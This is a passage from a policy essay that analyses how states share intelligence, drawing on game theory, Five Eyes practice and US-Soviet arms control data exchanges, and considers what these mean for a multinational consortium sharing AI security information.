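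A state that keeps sharing gains *b* − *c* every round. If it withholds once, it gains *b* in that round but nothing afterward, because its partner stops sharing for good. The state does at least as well by sharing as by withholding when *d* is at least *c*/*b*. If *b* is 5 and *c* is 2, sharing lasts when *d* is at least 0.40.

So far the partner always notices. If it notices only with probability *q*, a state that withholds will often keep both the secret and the relationship. Sharing then lasts only if

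*d* ≥ *c* / [*b* − (*b* − *c*)(1 − *q*)]

If the costs and benefits stay the same but cheating is detected only one time in five (*q* = 0.2), the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.77, so each state must care almost twice as much about the next round. If cheating is never detected, the threshold is 1, and no state that values the future even slightly less than the present will share.

The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be a next round. A government that thinks the consortium has a 30 percent chance of collapsing before the next exchange cannot have a *d* above 0.70. It would keep sharing if its partners always noticed cheating, but not if they noticed only one time in five. A government that expected to win the AI race within two years would have even less reason to care about the exchanges after that.

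The calculation assumes two identical states that share at the same time, with the same gains and losses in every round. It also assumes that neither state wrongly accuses the other of cheating. In practice, a partner that sends nothing may have nothing to send, and a state that treated every silence as cheating would soon end a good relationship. If the state were more forgiving, the penalty for cheating would shrink and the threshold would rise.

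Two states can keep sharing intelligence without trusting each other. In any single round, each may prefer to receive without giving, and share only because it wants the exchange to continue. Two governments could therefore build up a 20-year record of sharing even though either would exploit the other as soon as it benefited from doing so. The best evidence of good intentions comes from information that a state could have withheld without anyone noticing. If Washington warned Canberra about an intrusion that no Australian would ever have found, that would be better evidence than many notices about breaches already in the newspapers. When withholding is hard to detect, sharing is harder to sustain, but the sharing that does occur reveals more about a state's intentions.

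### Shared dangers and personal ties

In Kydd's model, a state's preferences are fixed and only beliefs about them change, but shared intelligence could change the preferences too. Suppose a government wants to race ahead while its rival holds back, and then receives convincing evidence that its own scientists might lose control of the model they are building. It could come to prefer mutual restraint to winning the race. The government would then be cooperative in Kydd's sense, and its rival would have good reason to trust it more, provided the rival could tell that the evidence had convinced the government.

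Byman interviewed more than 35 current and former security officials and experts for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, and found some support for the first half of this. A former official of an allied country told him that American assessments had shaped that country's view of the world in dozens of small ways, which brought the two countries closer over time. Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, similarly said that people working from roughly the same facts tend to reach roughly the same conclusions.

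The officials they were describing came from countries that were already allies. Between rivals, the same evidence could have the opposite effect. A test report showing that a model can break into power stations might persuade one government to slow down and another to get such a model as fast as it can. A shared view of threats also doesn't protect trust forever. Orden writes in *Rethinking European intelligence cooperation* that transatlantic cooperation produced a common understanding of threats and common professional norms, but that the new US administration has strained both shared interests and mutual trust.

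Those professional norms come from people working together, which is another way sharing could build trust. Byman reports that joint work and staff exchanges among the closest allies have created personal relationships, which have increased trust between institutions. Something similar could happen if evaluators from several AI security institutes spent months testing the same models. They would learn how careful their colleagues are and be more likely to notice when a colleague had stopped mentioning a subject. In the calculation above, this would raise *q*.

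Frigo interviewed security practitioners about intelligence sharing between Britain and the European Union after Brexit and found that trust at the lower levels made the relationship flexible. Long-term stability still depended on agreements between the governments, such as the security and defence partnership of 2025. The same seems true of AI. An evaluator in Beijing could trust a colleague in London completely and still believe the British government was hostile. Their trust would affect relations between the two states only if political leaders listened to their evaluators.

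### Hierarchy in place of trust

Walsh argues in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* that states often share intelligence successfully without much trust, because one of them controls the other. He writes that a supplier can invent, exaggerate or withhold intelligence, and a recipient can pass it on to a third country. Each can usually cheat undetected, since intelligence services rarely reveal their full sources even to other agencies of their own government.

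Reputation does not solve the problem either, because a government that publicly accused its partner of withholding intelligence would have to reveal details of the secret intelligence they had agreed to share. Walsh sees similar limits to costly signals, because secrecy makes it hard for a government to reassure its partners with commitments they can observe.

His solution is hierarchy. The stronger state decides how to interpret the agreement, monitors its partner from the inside and punishes cheating. In return, the weaker state gets money, protection or intelligence it could not collect itself. In the calculation above, hierarchy raises *q*. If monitoring raised *q* from 0.2 to 0.8, the discount factor needed to sustain sharing would fall from 0.77 to 0.45.

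His clearest case is West Germany after the Second World War. Reinhard Gehlen, who had run the German army's intelligence on the eastern front, rebuilt his organisation under American supervision. The Americans badly needed its extensive knowledge of Soviet forces. But some of its staff had been Nazis and were open to blackmail, and American officials feared that Soviet agents had infiltrated it. They also worried that West Germany might accept neutrality in return for reunification.

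The Americans therefore paid for much of the organisation's work and placed CIA staff in each of its departments. They received all its reports and insisted on knowing the identities of its personnel, which caused particular friction with Gehlen. James Critchfield, the CIA official who had investigated the organisation's value, later wrote that Gehlen's life would have been much easier with mutual trust. Even so, by Critchfield's account, the organisation's intelligence on the Soviet bloc was at least as good as what the Western powers produced themselves.

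The United States used lighter controls with Britain, whose foreign policy aims it thought were close to its own. So trust in Walsh's cases mainly affected how much control the Americans wanted, and low trust did not stop them from sharing.

A consortium led by the United States could use some of this with its smaller members. It would hardly work between Washington and Beijing, since neither would let the other's officials sit in every department of its AI security institute. Walsh considers hierarchy worthwhile only where a state can establish it with an acceptable burden, and between rivals of similar strength the burden would be enormous. Such rivals would have to rely on mutual inspection, or share only what the other side could check for itself.

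Setting up an organisation for sharing intelligence does not by itself create trust between its members. Walsh (2006), in *Intelligence‐Sharing in the European Union*, found that three European bodies gave national authorities useful technical channels but did not overcome the members' mistrust of each other's interests. Gruszczak, in *Prospects for stronger and more effective European intelligence cooperation*, describes governments that endorsed more intelligence work at the European level and then contributed little to it. The reasons he lists include low trust in the EU's intelligence capabilities, differing laws and repeated spying scandals.

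### Does sharing create trust or follow it?

Yoder and Haynes's experiment comes closer than other research to separating cause from effect. It tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates.

The experimenters paired players at random and gave each one either cooperative or exploitative payoffs. Players knew their own type, but only the probability that their partner was cooperative, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Each pair played two rounds, with first-round stakes ranging from one fifth to twice those of the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and rated their confidence in the guess. Because the experimenters assigned both the initial trust and the stakes at random, they could see how each affected what followed.

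Players' trust in a partner rose more after the partner cooperated at high stakes, because they recognised that such a move was more likely to come from a cooperative player. Cooperative players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, but nearly 85 percent when the stakes were highest. However, cooperative players were also more reluctant to take the risk at high stakes, so pairs of them did best in the second round after medium stakes in the first, as Kydd's model implies.

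But the effects were much weaker than in the model. Even at the best first-round stakes, both players cooperated in the second round in only slightly more than 40 percent of cooperative pairs. Initial trust also mattered a great deal, although Kydd had concluded that cooperative states could reassure each other however little trust they began with. When the chance of a cooperative partner was one third, 60 to 80 percent of cooperative pairs failed to cooperate even after a first round with medium stakes. Many players earned less because they were too pessimistic. In one version of the game with high initial trust, cooperating in the first round earned an average of 91 cents and refusing earned 65.

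The experiment is good evidence that trust causes cooperation and that costly cooperation causes trust. It is much weaker evidence of how large these effects would be between governments. The players were individuals risking small sums, they knew the exact odds that their partner was cooperative, and they cooperated by pressing a key rather than by handing over a secret. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that leaders might reason more carefully than students, but leaders also have more to lose.

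Evidence about real governments is closer to the subject but makes cause and effect harder to separate. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* relates the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War, but this is a single case whose outcome Kydd already knew. Walsh compared two American partnerships using declassified documents, most of them from the American side. His German case shows that valuable sharing can begin with very little trust, but not whether trust then grew. The Americans gave up control of Gehlen's organisation shortly after West Germany joined NATO, perhaps because years of sharing had reassured them, or perhaps because the alliance now tied West Germany to the West.

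In *The social ties that bind*, Tuinier (2025) argues, contrary to Walsh, that calculations of gain and risk cannot explain how much intelligence services in the European Union share. The evidence comes from in-depth interviews with senior intelligence professionals, who can describe things that no document records. But Tuinier assumes from the start that trust and social relations matter, studies only how they matter, and is wary of extending the findings beyond the EU. Byman and Frigo also relied on interviews about existing relationships. None of the three could compare these relationships with what would have happened if the same countries had not shared intelligence.

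I think the evidence supports Walsh more than Tuinier on how sharing begins, and Kydd more than the offensive realists on what it can do afterwards.

### When sharing lowers trust

Sharing information lowers trust when a hostile state would be more likely than a friendly one to share the same information. An alarming report about a third country's AI project, delivered the week before members vote on punishing that country, could be an honest warning or an attempt to influence the vote. A recipient that thinks an attempt to influence the vote is more likely should trust the supplier less than it would have without the report.

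South Korea has had suspicions of this kind about the United States, according to Byman. South Korea had limited satellite and signals intelligence, so it had trouble checking what Washington told it about North Korea. Some South Koreans claim that Washington knowingly gave them false information that North Korea had sold nuclear material to Libya, when the real supplier was Pakistan. South Korean reports also claim that Washington held back details when North Korean commandos landed from a submarine in 1996, to avoid raising tensions. Whether or not the claims are true, such worries helped persuade South Korea to build up its own signals intelligence.

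A warning can also reveal spying. If the United States told an ally that thieves had copied a model from one of the ally's laboratories, the ally might ask how the Americans knew. They could have learned by watching the thieves or by watching the laboratory. Allies have reason to consider the second possibility, since leaks in 2013 indicated that the United States was monitoring German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Byman adds that intelligence officers sometimes use their contacts with a partner service to recruit spies in it, so closer cooperation can look like a threat.

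Disclosing a hidden capability can raise another state's trust, but it can also raise the level of trust that state needs before it should cooperate. Suppose Washington reports a flaw in the software that runs China's power grid, and Beijing realises that only an extremely capable model could have found it. The report is a costly signal, and it might raise Beijing's trust from 0.40 to 0.64. But Beijing also learns that the United States could harm it far more than it had thought. If the loss from being exploited rises from 1 to 3 in Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, a cooperative state needs trust of 0.75 rather than 0.50 before it should cooperate, so Beijing would still have good reason to refuse.

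## How allied intelligence services share

Allies have less reason than rivals to fear each other's hidden capabilities, and the Five Eyes states have exchanged secrets since the Second World War. Even so, an American report can take weeks to reach London, and some reports are never shared even though the Americans trust the British.

### From an intercepted email to an ally's desk

Suppose the NSA intercepts an email about a delivery of several thousand AI chips to a windowless building abroad. It writes a report on the email, with a classification that determines how closely readers must guard the report and a marking that determines which countries' officials may see it. An analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) compares the report with one from a CIA informant and concludes that a foreign government is fitting out a secret data centre. The analyst wants to share this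 conclusion with Britain.

The DIA cannot decide this alone, because under the American directive on foreign disclosure, the agency that produced a piece of intelligence decides whether another country may have it. The analyst therefore has to ask both the NSA and the CIA, and the directive generally gives them seven working days to answer a routine request. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) reports that the DIA often waited weeks just to confirm that another agency had already shared a report with a Five Eyes partner. The two agencies might approve only a "tearline", a version that leaves out some of the information. London would then learn about the chips and the building, but perhaps not that anyone had intercepted an email.

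Once the British have the report, they cannot treat it as their own. Under originator control, which the British call the control principle, a recipient may not pass intelligence on without the supplier's consent. The recipient may not even disclose that it received anything, according to *International Partnerships* (2023), by the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies. To warn the Dutch about the building, Britain would first need Washington's permission.

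The rule protects the source and also keeps analysts from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Britain quietly told the Dutch what an American report said, and the Dutch then warned Australia, which already had the report. Australian analysts might take the Dutch warning as confirmation, although both the warning and the report came from the same email. This could easily happen with intelligence on secret AI projects, where one or two intercepts may be the only evidence.

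When a recipient breaches the control principle, the supplier stops sending intelligence or the dispute moves up to politicians; no court punishes the breach. One example is the case of Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian national and British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. He said that he had been tortured and that British intelligence officers had been complicit. In 2010 the Court of Appeal published seven short sub-paragraphs of American intelligence about his treatment, over the British government's objections. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament calls this a clear breach of the principle and says the relationship "took a heavy blow". The government repaired the damage only by promising a law to stop courts from ordering such disclosures. Parliament passed the law in 2013.

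An AI consortium would have the same problem, because a government cannot promise that its courts will keep shared information secret. Someone injured by an AI system might well ask a court to order the release of an incident notice that a foreign government had supplied in confidence.

### Why American officials write NOFORN

The marking NOFORN means "not releasable to foreign nationals" and bars sharing a report even with the other Five Eyes countries. Officials apply it to far more than the most sensitive secrets. Corbett and Danoy, a retired British air vice-marshal and a former American intelligence official, trace this partly to the disclosure directive, which encourages agencies to write reports that allies can read but limits sharing to cases where they can identify a benefit to the United States. A cautious agency can therefore cite the directive as a reason to refuse.

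Individual analysts have even stronger reasons to be cautious. They risk punishment and, in rare cases, prosecution if they wrongly release a report, but almost nothing if they wrongly withhold one. Asking for permission also takes time, and the disclosure officers who could help are often analysts who do the job as an extra duty with little training. An analyst who has considered NOFORN material has to mark the whole report NOFORN, even if none of that material appears in it. Some people also think a more restrictive marking makes a report look more important, and Corbett and Danoy each saw colleagues change releasable reports to NOFORN for this reason. One foreign intelligence official told Byman that information from the official's own service had later appeared with a NOFORN label.

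Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation, by contrast, makes every finished report releasable to the Five Eyes unless someone very senior approves a tighter restriction. Corbett and Danoy want the United States to adopt the same default, and say that an accidental disclosure to a Five Eyes partner would probably do little damage. They may be right, but the British government helped pay for their paper, and British intelligence would benefit if the United States took their advice.

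Overclassification also makes it harder for partners to judge each other's intentions. In the earlier example, receiving an item that was risky to share raised trust from 0.40 to 0.64, and a refusal lowered it to 0.16. Suppose bureaucracy blocks 60 percent of the items that either type of partner would have shared. An item that arrives still raises trust to 0.64, but receiving nothing lowers it only to 0.34, because the partner may have been willing to share. This limits the damage that bureaucratic delays do to trust, but it also lets a partner that withholds items on purpose blame bureaucracy.

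### How the Five Eyes began

The BBC's *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact that grew into Five Eyes* reports that American and British codebreakers began meeting at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, citing a diary entry from February 1941, ten months before the United States entered the war. In 1943 the two countries signed the BRUSA agreement on communications intelligence, and on 5 March 1946 they signed its peacetime successor, later named UKUSA. It covers foreign communications, and the parties agreed to exchange intercepted messages, decryptions and translations, codebreaking methods, and what they learned about other countries' equipment and procedures.

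The partners worked out how to protect shared intelligence before they signed the agreement. The NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* includes joint regulations on security and dissemination from January and February 1946, the earliest dated six weeks before the agreement. The partners kept revising such rules for years, and one annex on classifying and handling the material dates from 1959. Each side therefore knew how the other would label and store its secrets.

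The Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022) recounts that Britain sponsored the other three members. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The partnership was between agencies more than between political leaders, since no Australian prime minister knew of the agreement until 1973.

The early members did not share everything. Byman notes that Britain had doubts about American security during the war, and that both countries restricted what Australia received because its procedures were lax. Much of the Australian cabinet could not see the material. Britain also withheld its assessments on Palestine from the United States because it thought American officials sympathised too much with one side.

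Today the Five Eyes members share intercepted communications by default. In human intelligence, by contrast, a service normally runs its informants alone, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Five Eyes*. The members also divide the work. Australia covers communications in its own region, and an Australian defence study found that the United States did not duplicate this effort. At the end of their day, British analysts of satellite images can pass an urgent task to colleagues in the United States and Canada, who pass it to Australia and New Zealand, who pass it back to Britain.

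Staff from the five countries work in each other's agencies and run some facilities together, such as the American-Australian base at Pine Gap. But Byman found that Five Eyes officers posted to American agencies often have to sit in separate parts of the office. One official complained that the Americans "don't trust us to go to the bathroom". Corbett and Danoy add that visitors typically have to send proof of their security clearances six weeks before a meeting, which rules out most meetings about a sudden crisis.

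A new AI consortium would lack most of what makes sharing between allied intelligence services work. Its members might not have a common language, similar laws, connected secure networks, or any reason to accept each other's security clearances. They could develop some of these within a few years, particularly if they limited the consortium to allies.

A more basic difference is that the Five Eyes mainly exchange secrets about other countries, whereas members of an AI consortium would need to report on their own companies and perhaps their own governments. This is more embarrassing and gives partners information they could use against them. The Five Eyes have much less experience with this kind of reporting. The UKUSA agreement, for example, did not require Britain to tell the United States about accidents in British laboratories.

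### Why services prefer to deal with one partner

Intelligence services usually prefer to exchange secrets with one country at a time. Byman explains that every additional recipient increases the risk of a spy, a press leak or a careless mistake. He quotes the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that the least trusted member generally determines the quality of a group's exchange.

Suppose a country shares a secret with five partners. Four each have a 1 percent chance of leaking it, and the fifth has a 20 percent chance. The chance that at least one partner leaks it is about 23 percent, but without the fifth it would be less than 4 percent. The supplier will therefore write a report cautious enough for the fifth partner, and the other four will get the same version. It is also easier to know whom to blame for a leak when only one partner received the secret.

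A mutual defense treaty evidently does not commit states to share their best intelligence with each other. NATO's 32 members have promised to defend each other, and they have a shared network for classified material. But Turkey and Hungary have at times cooperated with Russia, so other members worry about what might reach Moscow. According to Byman, members of some such groups send each other broad reports with little detail because they fear that somebody will compromise the information.

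The so-called Fourteen Eyes is a looser arrangement in which the Five Eyes and nine European countries, including Germany, France and Sweden, coordinate the exchange of military signals intelligence. It covers a narrower subject than NATO and has fewer members, so a country that supplies intelligence has fewer recipients to worry about. But the nine do not get the automatic sharing or the protection from spying that the Five Eyes have. According to an internal NSA document leaked in 2013, the agency could, and often did, target the communications of most such partners. The arrangement shows that states can exchange useful intelligence for years while at least one of them spies on the others.

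The United States has since organised the Framework Intelligence Group to release information classified Secret (a level below Top Secret) to 14 states. Its members are the same as those of the Fourteen Eyes, except that Japan replaces Sweden. An AI consortium could copy this design by giving a small group the most sensitive reports and a larger one the rest. But one of Corbett and Danoy's interviewees warned that allies notice when others meet without them, and that this also damages trust.

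### What Byman's interviewees complained about

Byman's examples come mainly from Australia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain. He sorts the obstacles to sharing into five kinds: mistrust, fear of losing autonomy, security, incompatible systems, and bureaucracy.

Allies can mistrust each other for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A Polish official recalled that the United States cancelled its missile defence plans with Poland on 17 September 2009, the seventieth anniversary of the Soviet invasion. The timing was presumably an oversight. Autonomy is a problem even inside the Five Eyes. By one 2017 account, the United States provided 90 percent of the intelligence shared with Australia, and a country that depends so heavily on one supplier may lose the ability to form its own view.

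The United States and its allies each worry that the other will leak secrets, the allies because they have seen American secrets leak repeatedly. A Five Eyes official told Byman that services can have an agreement to share without having the computers to do it. Japan's five major intelligence agencies often do not share with each other, so each has its own relationship with the Americans. Stephen Lander, a former head of Britain's Security Service, said that some countries store haystacks while others keep only needles. A service that keeps only the important items would not know what to do with a mass of raw data. An AI consortium could have the same trouble if one member sent millions of lines of agent logs to another that expected a two-page summary.

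Byman recommends starting with low-risk subjects, which would expose these faults when little is at stake. Besides climate security, he suggests information from public sources and commercial satellites, which the United States, Australia, India and Japan have used to track Chinese maritime smuggling. He would also set deadlines after which certain reports go to allies automatically unless someone formally objects. The deadlines might help more than the low-risk subjects, because delay alone would no longer stop a report from being shared.

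Byman's interviews were anonymous, so nobody outside the study can check who said what, or whether most interviewees would agree with a remark he quotes. Officials from allied countries want more American intelligence, so they have reason to blame American red tape. Byman asked mainly about problems, although the vast majority of his interviewees stressed the value of existing sharing. He acknowledges that it is impossible to measure what more sharing would have achieved. All five countries are American partners, so the study can't show which obstacles would matter most between rivals.

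Byman broadly agrees with Corbett and Danoy, but their evidence is not independent. Byman cites Corbett and Danoy's paper, and both works contain the same anonymous remark that the United States has no policy on sharing information, only security policies with exceptions. Counting this as the view of two officials would count one source twice, a mistake that originator control helps analysts avoid.

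### Did sharing build the trust?

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a huge amount of secret material, some of which allegedly came from Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. British agencies told the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament that the leaks caused "a severe dip in intelligence output". Some working practices changed, but the committee heard of no significant breakdown in trust between GCHQ and the NSA. GCHQ said that a later dispute between the two governments over the Chinese company Huawei did not reduce the scale or quality of the agencies' cooperation.

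The relationship may have survived the enormous American leak because Britain depended on the United States, rather than because decades of sharing had made it strong. The committee points out that the leak caused no serious rift, whereas seven sub-paragraphs from a British court did in the Mohamed case. Britain had strong reasons not to retaliate over the leak. About half of the source material that its Defence Intelligence organisation uses comes from the United States, and GCHQ's director told the committee that in some areas his agency could not operate if the Americans walked away. A partner too dependent to leave will often behave just like one that trusts. This fits Walsh's argument about hierarchy, although GCHQ's director also said that the Americans depend on Britain for some capabilities.

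GCHQ and NSA (2021) gave another explanation in a joint statement for the agreement's 75th anniversary, saying the alliance had "built on a history of strong shared values". Such praise is to be expected in an anniversary statement. Shared values and a common language probably made cooperation easier, but they do not explain why it changed over time. Britain, the United States and Australia already had a common language and similar political systems in the 1940s, when Australia could not get the most sensitive material. Australia has since had to improve its facilities and counterintelligence to receive more from the United States. Japan, which has a different language and fought against the Five Eyes countries, has also gained better access to sensitive American equipment by improving its security.

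A shared threat can start intelligence sharing very quickly. Corbett and Danoy note that the United States sharply increased its sharing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, even with countries that were not its usual partners. The Five Eyes alliance also began during a war, but it has outlasted both that war and the Soviet Union, so no single enemy can have held it together. The members' common procedures and dependence on each other probably did more to keep it going.

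When intelligence officers talk about trusting a partner, they often mean trusting it to keep secrets rather than believing it has good intentions. Britain's wartime doubts about the United States were about how well it protected secrets, and an official of SIS, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the parliamentary committee that it has to be "pretty sure" a hostile country has not infiltrated a partner before they run operations together. Years of careful handling are good evidence of a partner's competence but weaker evidence of its good intentions, because a hostile partner that wanted to receive more secrets would also guard them carefully.

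The division of labour is better evidence that sharing built the kind of trust a consortium needs. When the United States leaves a region to Australia, it gives up some of its ability to notice if Australia misleads it. The two countries are unlikely to have started with such an arrangement in the 1940s. But the arrangement also saves money, and the United States could rebuild its own coverage if it had to. The history suggests that sharing can deepen trust between states that are already friendly, but offers little evidence that it could create trust between enemies.

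### Joint advice on AI security

The Five Eyes already publish work on AI together. In April 2024 cybersecurity agencies from all five countries advised organisations on protecting the AI systems they deploy, including the model weights. In May 2025 several of the same agencies issued advice on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. The public warning about frontier AI and cyberattacks followed in June 2026.

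Publishing joint advice is very different from exchanging intelligence. Anyone can read the advice, including the thieves it describes, so the agencies must leave out whatever would reveal a source, a victim or a gap in their own knowledge. It also requires nothing of the governments that sign it. The agencies had to agree on the text and on which dangers deserved attention. They may also have exchanged secret reports while writing it, but an outsider can't tell whether they did.

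Suppose GCHQ discovered that a foreign service had copied the weights of an American company's unreleased model. GCHQ might name the company, the thieves and the computer that held the stolen copy in a report to the NSA. The NSA could not pass this on without British consent, even to warn another ally that the thieves were about to attack it. That ally could still read the published advice to guard its model weights, but would presumably learn nothing new from it.

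## How rival states exchange warnings and military data

Rival states mostly tell each other about themselves, for example when they will test a missile or how many warheads their missiles carry. Washington and Moscow exchanged tens of thousands of such messages while aiming nuclear weapons at each other. Rivals seldom pool secrets about other countries the way the Five Eyes do. A consortium that included rivals would also depend on members reporting on themselves.

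| Exchange | What states sent | How a recipient could check it | Volume | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Leaders' written messages | Only with its own intelligence | Hourly tests; about 20 real messages in the 1967 Middle East war | The Kremlin said in November 2024 that a secure line existed but was not in use |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Standard notices, such as the date and place of a missile test | Satellites and radar would see the launch | More than 25,000 notices under New START alone | Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending launch notices |
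| New START, 2010 | Twice-yearly data on long-range nuclear forces | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side, plus satellites | 328 inspections | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Vienna Document, 1990 | Yearly data on armed forces; notice of large exercises | Inspections and visits to military units | Roughly a hundred or more checks a year before the pandemic | Formally in force, but Russia stopped supplying its data in 2023 |
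| Open Skies, 1992 | Photographs from agreed flights | Both sides inspected the cameras and flew together | More than 1,500 flights | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; other members remain |

### Messages in a crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link and opened it that August. The link used teleprinters, not the red telephone of legend, because written messages give translators time to get the words right. Each side encrypted its messages with random keys that it used only once, so neither had to reveal its own cipher machines to the other.

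On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship, in what Israel called a mistake. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft were only going to investigate. He might have said the same thing if he were about to bomb Egypt, but Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went. Johnson's message helped because it explained a movement that the Soviets could see and might have misread.

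In December 1979, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and President Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader. The hotline worked, but Brezhnev's message lowered trust. Carter said publicly that Brezhnev had not told the truth, and that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else since he took office.

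### Routine notices

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle more routine messages. The United States and the Soviet Union each opened one under a 1987 agreement, and their staff work day and night, sending notices on standard forms. A 1988 agreement required each side to announce every test of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads would land.

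A launch notice mainly protects the country that sends it, by reducing the risk that the other side will mistake a test for an attack. It also reveals little that the other side would not learn from its own satellites the next day. In the model of repeated exchange, the sender therefore loses almost nothing by sharing, or even gains, so a state will keep sending notices even if it cares nothing for the relationship. This is presumably why Russia promised to continue them in 2023, when it was abandoning almost everything else. Decades of punctual launch notices are therefore poor evidence of good intentions.

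In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to cyber incidents, which makes the centres the nearest precedent for an AI channel. American officials later told journalists that the United States used the link on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Unlike a launch notice, the warning implied an accusation, and a government gains nothing by confirming an accusation against it.

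### Data and inspections

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Twice a year they exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and launchers, and between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as when a missile was moved to a repair plant. Together they averaged almost six notices a day in the treaty's first twelve years.

Inspectors could test the data without seeing everything. When they arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so they could count the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. Since the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, lying about any of them was risky. Accepting these inspections was much stronger evidence of good faith than sending a launch notice,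 because a state that planned to cheat had good reason to refuse them.

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. To press Russia to return, the United States then withheld its own data and most of its notices. Russia did not return, so each government had to estimate the other's warhead numbers without inspections or full data exchanges, and satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders announced a new dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the United States did not publish the document, according to *البيت الأبيض* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

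The Vienna Document covers conventional forces and binds 57 states politically but not legally. Its members must announce exercises of at least 9,000 troops 42 days ahead and invite observers to those of at least 13,000. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, but several Western governments believed the true number was far higher. A numerical threshold gives states a reason to keep exercises just below it or to underreport their size.

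The document also lets a state ask a neighbour to explain unusual military activity, and the neighbour has 48 hours to answer. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia about the troops near its border. Russia did not answer in time, and it invaded on 24 February. Its silence was a useful warning, though Ukraine and its partners had many others by then.

### Photographs that everyone could show

Under the Open Skies treaty, a member could fly its aircraft over another member's territory after giving 72 hours' notice. It carried that country's officials on board and gave the country a copy of the images, which any other member could buy. The aircraft could photograph objects down to about 30 centimetres across. American and Russian spy satellites took better pictures, so the treaty mattered more to countries without such satellites. Governments could also discuss the aircraft's photographs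 with each other without exposing a secret camera, which they cannot easily do with images from spy satellites.

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee in writing that they would not pass images of Russia to Washington, and withdrew in December 2021 after it did not get the assurances it wanted. A consortium of rivals could easily have the same quarrel, since a member that left could still receive information from its allies inside while giving nothing in return.

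### The warning centre that never opened

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase.

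The United States and Russia agreed in June 2000 to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together day and night and exchange what their satellites and radars detected. For each launch, they would report the time and place, the general type of missile, its direction, and when and where it would probably come down. Officers from the two countries had already worked together over the New Year of 2000, when both governments feared that the date change would confuse their computers. Russian officers sat beside American ones at an air force base in Colorado and watched the warning data.

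The Moscow centre never opened. The governments could not agree on who would be liable if American staff or contractors caused damage, or on whether Russia would tax the equipment. Their relations also worsened after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to revive the project in 2009, but this also produced no result. A tax dispute alone probably could not have stopped a centre that either president badly wanted. The Colorado arrangement had a fixed deadline, whereas the governments could put off the permanent centre every year without visible harm.

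The design was also weak at ruling out a deliberate attack. If Russian radar detected a missile and the American officer in the room said it was a research rocket, this would prove little, because the United States would have told its officer to say the same during an attack. The centre would have been most useful for a launch by a third country, when neither side had a reason to lie, or for catching a faulty sensor in calm times. An AI centre would have the same limits. Its staff could help identify a criminal group's agent, but they could hardly prove that their own government was not behind an attack.

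### Helping a rival to lock its weapons

In the early 1960s American laboratories developed permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming without the right code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech that he expected Moscow to notice.

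The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan to explain why some attempts to share nuclear safety technology succeed and others fail. He argues that political will is necessary, but the complexity of the technology determines what else the states need. A government can share a simple device by describing the concept and leaving its rival's engineers to build their own version. A complex system depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down, so the two states' engineers must work together long enough to trust each other and talk about weaknesses.

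American cooperation with Russia in the 1990s is the best example of the second kind of sharing. The director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory visited his Russian counterparts in 1992, and scientists from both countries then spent years improving how Russia guarded and counted its nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories began a smaller exchange in the same decade, but it collapsed after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The United States also reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with coded locks, for fear of revealing too much about its own weapons.

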